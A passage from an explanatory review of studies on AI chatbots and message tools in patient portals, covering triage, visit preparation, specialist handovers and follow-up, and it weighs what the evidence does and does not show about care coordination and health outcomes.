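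The AI's questions added more for some messages than for others. For a patient with COVID-19 and a very painful throat, the care team had asked only, "Do you have strep?", while Vanderbilt's own model generated questions about fever, shortness of breath, vaccination and current medicines. For a urinary infection, the two sets of questions differed much less, and only the care team's covered blood in the urine.

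With a simple prompt, GPT-4's questions scored 4.1 out of 5 for completeness but 2.5 for conciseness. The care team's questions scored 4.1 for conciseness. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-4's questions scored 3.6 on both measures.

Later accounts overstate the findings of Liu and colleagues' study. Vanderbilt's launch announcement says AI-written questions were more useful than clinicians' own. The hospital's model did score higher, 4.2 to 3.5, but the difference could be due to chance. He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, write that the questions reduced back-and-forth messaging. Liu and colleagues did not measure that, and no patient answered any of the questions.

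### Routing the problem

Software that sorts patient messages can keep some from reaching doctors at all, while reply drafts save doctors seconds at best. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* covers nearly 5 million messages that the health system's patients sent over five months in 2023. An AI system labelled three-quarters of them, and regional staff resolved 1.5 million, about 30% of the total, before they reached a doctor's inbox. Staff still had to handle those messages, and the count doesn't show how many they would have resolved without the labels.

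Patients can also route themselves. Since October 2024, Kaiser's 4.9 million patients in Southern California have been able to book care by typing what they need in their own words, according to Kaiser Permanente's *AI-powered patient portal enhances access, safety, and patient satisfaction*. Lubell (2026) reports in *Intuitive AI portal “drives” patients where they need to go* that the software also raises alerts for serious conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Kaiser Permanente is adding AI to its patient portal*, 3% of patients gave up before finishing, down from 30%. One of the physicians behind the tool told the magazine that it matched about half of its users to what they needed.

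That is a large improvement in scheduling, but it is weaker evidence of better coordination, because a patient can book easily and still end up with the wrong kind of visit.

The strongest trial of a language model at this step took place at hospital reception desks in China, where patients ask where to go and what to bring. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* compared nurses working alone with nurses working alongside an audio chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 and used each hospital's information. Patients mostly talked to the chatbot. When the software flagged an answer as uncertain, a nurse immediately checked or changed it.

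*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results, for 2,164 outpatients. Repeated rounds of question and answer occurred 3.2% of the time with the chatbot and 14.4% without it. Signs of negative emotion were also less common with the chatbot (2.4% compared with 7.8%), and average satisfaction was higher (3.91 out of 5 compared with 3.39). Ratings of factual accuracy and safety did not differ significantly.

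Reviewers later identified 40 chatbot answers that were doubtful or potentially harmful. The safeguard software had flagged all but six of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

El Arab and colleagues' analysis also seems to have treated every patient as independent, although twenty nurses switched between the two arrangements every four hours. Patients who meet the same nurse on the same shift tend to have similar experiences, so the results look more certain than they are. The gap in repeated questions is probably wide enough to remain in an analysis that accounted for this.

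Not having to ask twice makes things easier for patients. The researchers did not track what happened to patients afterwards, or measure response times or the nurses' total workload, so the trial can't show whether more people got the care they needed.

### Preparing for a visit

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can help patients prepare for a doctor's visit. Google ran the study in its health app from November 2025 to May 2026, comparing two chatbots built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had brief instructions to answer health questions without giving medical advice. The other asked about the visit and the patient's history, explained what was likely to happen, answered questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary, in that order. It had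 a standard and a concise version, which the researchers analysed together because their results were similar.

Among the 802 adults in the analysis, those who used the structured chatbot felt better prepared.

| Outcome | Structured chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Clinicians rated every step of the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
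| Clinicians rated every step medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The difference in safety could be due to chance. Since both chatbots used the same model, the gain came from the instructions, which a hospital can write for itself. But every participant had a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how either one compares with a handwritten list.

The 802 were also the most engaged members of a much larger group. Google randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started a conversation. The analysis excluded more than half of those, mostly because they had typed nothing about health or had come in by another route. The clinicians rated only completed conversations, and 42% of conversations ended early.

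Clinicians' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with the patient's. Tan and colleagues conclude that helpfulness to the patient and clinical quality are independent, which goes a little further than their test supports. They tested whether each correlation was stronger than 0.30, so they could have missed a weaker one. Clinicians also rated nearly every conversation safe, which left little variation to compare with patients' ratings. The result is still one more reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of clinical quality.

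What happened at the appointment matters more for coordination, but there is little evidence about it. Two weeks later, 59 people who had since seen a clinician answered a follow-up survey. Of the 46 who had used the structured chatbot, 33 (72%) had raised the topics they prepared, as had 9 of the 13 (69%) who had used the control. The clinicians were not asked whether the visits went better.

A portal could go further than Google's app, because it already holds the patient's results. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o and a small open model wrote questions for patients to ask, based on laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines from nine real but anonymous records. 134 adults with chronic conditions rated 30 of GPT-4o's questions on behalf of an invented patient. They found 25 reasonably easy to understand but only 19 reasonably useful. Family physicians judged some of the questions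 clinically inappropriate, and the researchers want a clinician to review such lists before patients see them.

Even so, a list like this could have helped the UC San Diego volunteer with polyps, who did not ask about follow-up. Oracle has similar plans for its portal. HIT Consultant reported in 2025 that patients would be able to ask before an appointment whether a new prescription might be affecting their glucose level.

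### Handing over to another clinician

The largest trial of a handover tool also comes from China, where patients often go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that takes the patient's history and writes a report for the specialist. It suggests up to three diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. The researchers randomly assigned patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it, and analysed data from 2,069 of them.

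Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists spent another 15 seconds reading each report, so they saved a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they put in over two minutes more than the control group. The extra time may not have been much of a burden, since patients in these hospitals waited more than half an hour anyway. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, still describes the time saving as partly a transfer of effort to patients, and doubts that shorter visits are better when visits are already so short.

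Tao and colleagues also report that the "care coordination" score rose from 1.73 to 3.69 out of 5. Specialists gave the report this score for how much it helped them care for the patient. Specialists in the control group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, as Basu points out, and almost any history would be worth more than that. The score is good evidence that specialists want a history in advance, but it doesn't show that the right person learned something they would otherwise have missed or acted differently because of it.

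A classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes on patients who had used PreA from their notes on other patients. The researchers, who had arranged for PreA's report to appear on the patient's phone to prevent copying, take this as a sign that specialists were not simply copying the AI. It could equally mean that the report had little effect. Because the report was on the patient's phone, it was presumably also missing from the chart when the next clinician opened it.

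El Arab and colleagues describe a tool with a firmer handover to nurses. An AI voice system made 1,606 calls to patients with upcoming procedures, gave them approved instructions, collected their answers and passed on certain concerns. A registered nurse had to review and sign off every call, so a named person was responsible for what the patient had said. The study estimated 8.9 minutes of nursing time per patient, compared with the 20 minutes nurses said the job usually took. That saving is uncertain because the study had no concurrent usual-care group and the estimate left out long gaps between signatures.

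### Following up

Hospitals mostly measure follow-up by counting messages. Epic, the vendor, reports that patients at Memorial Hermann sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians started their comments from an AI draft, and that each draft saved clinicians nine seconds. Even if clinicians saved that much time on all 55,000 messages, the total would be about 138 hours across the health system. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft. If they used drafts more often for normal results, patients would have had fewer questions anyway.

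The reported 58% fall in billing messages at Rush also comes from Epic. Pennic (2026), in *HIMSS26*, cites it while calling Emmie a "patient-facing triage layer", but a drop in billing messages is not evidence that Emmie can triage.

Some patients stop sending clinical messages because they have understood, and others because an explanation has wrongly reassured them, so a message count alone cannot show whether a fall is good or bad.

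Some patients already use chatbots to do much of their own follow-up between visits. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of each time they consulted a clinician or a chatbot about their health. Of the 587 entries, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both and 29 involved only a clinician.

The patients used chatbots throughout their care. Eighteen said chatbots had helped them describe their symptoms accurately before a visit. One woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy asked about her recovery every day and used the answers to tell normal healing from warning signs. Another went to hospital for an ear examination because a chatbot told her the problem might be serious. One patient followed a chatbot's advice to stop after one round of the treatment her doctor had recommended, and the doctor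 later agreed that this was reasonable.

One participant complained that her chatbot couldn't remember what she had asked the day before and often contradicted its own advice. A portal assistant with access to the patient's record should do better on diagnoses and medicines, but it would still lack access to earlier conversations unless the hospital let it keep and reuse them.

The diary study probably overstates how much people rely on chatbots. The participants were 25 years old on average, nearly all had a degree, and all had used these tools for health before they joined. The researchers also paid them only for days on which they recorded a consultation. But the study does show that on most of the days these patients sought advice, their doctors were not involved and presumably never heard about it, which hospitals can't learn from their own data.

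### A visit without the symptom

Suppose the woman with stomach pain tells a portal assistant on Tuesday evening that it has hurt since Sunday. The assistant asks how bad the pain is, reasonably judges that it can wait a day or two, and books her a visit for Thursday morning. Her doctor's schedule shows a fifteen-minute appointment labelled "stomach". If the hospital keeps the assistant's chats out of the medical record, as Sutter does, the doctor can't see what she said about when the pain started or how bad it is.

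Every figure the hospital collects would look good, because the patient finished her booking, no message reached the in-basket, and she might well give the assistant a thumbs-up. The assistant made scheduling easier, but it worsened the coordination of her care. If she had sent a message instead, her doctor would probably have read it on Wednesday and might have found the gallstones then.

Waiting for the doctor to ask her on Thursday would usually be enough, and most visits work that way. It fails if the pain gets worse on Wednesday, or if she feels better on Thursday and cancels, because nobody in the clinic would know that a patient with gallstones, on a drug with a gallbladder warning, had three days of pain.

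Attaching a summary of the chat to the appointment would inform the doctor, but two days late if the doctor first opens the schedule on Thursday morning. Someone would also have to read the summary on Wednesday, as the nurses read the calls before a procedure. That would create work that the assistant was supposed to remove. A hospital could limit this work by forwarding only new symptoms in patients with a relevant history, but the software would then have to recognise which history is relevant.

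### A question between two specialists

Now suppose an endocrinologist prescribes the injection and a surgeon once saw her about the gallstones. Her pain has settled, and she asks through the portal whether it is safe to stay on the drug. Her question is about a medicine, so the software sends it to the endocrinologist, who replies that she should check with the surgeon because of the gallstones. The surgeon replies that the gallstones need no treatment at present and that whoever prescribed the drug should decide about it.

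Both replies are accurate, polite and perhaps very quick, and an AI could have drafted either one, but the patient still doesn't know whether to take the next dose on Friday.

*Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* (2026) describes a patient under several specialists who used AI to write a single short summary. It could go to all of them and to primary care, in place of repeated explanations on the phone. This is one family's experience, but the method takes little effort and would suit this case. Each specialist would see what the other had been asked, although the summary would not settle which of them should decide.

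Software can't work out who is responsible for answering the question by reading the message more carefully. The clinics have to agree on a rule, for instance that whoever prescribes a drug decides whether to stop it, after consulting anyone else they need to. A portal tool could then apply the rule by sending the question to the endocrinologist, copying in the surgeon, and keeping the thread open until one of them has given the patient an instruction. None of the trials in this section tested anything like this. Most of them measured a single conversation or visit, where a question that neither clinic took responsibility for would not show up.

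### Effects on health

No study has yet shown that a portal assistant or a reply draft improves patients' health. The trials of the reception chatbot and PreA did not measure health outcomes, and Google's study had too few follow-up answers to assess them. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI in nursing and related work published up to September 2026. They found no evidence of lasting benefit to patients, or of less work for nurses once checking and correcting are included.

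An earlier review found one language model in routine care that seemed to help people recover, though not in a portal. The review, *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), searched for studies up to April 2025 and found only four that qualified. One followed 244 patients in group therapy for depression and anxiety in Britain, some using a GPT-4 support tool and others using standard worksheets. The dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among those with the tool, and more of them recovered.

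Patients who used the tool more also did better, but people who are recovering may find it easier to keep up with their exercises. Fewer than one in five patients were still using the app by the sixth week. The tool was narrower in scope than a portal assistant, since it supported treatment that a therapist had already chosen and was still supervising.
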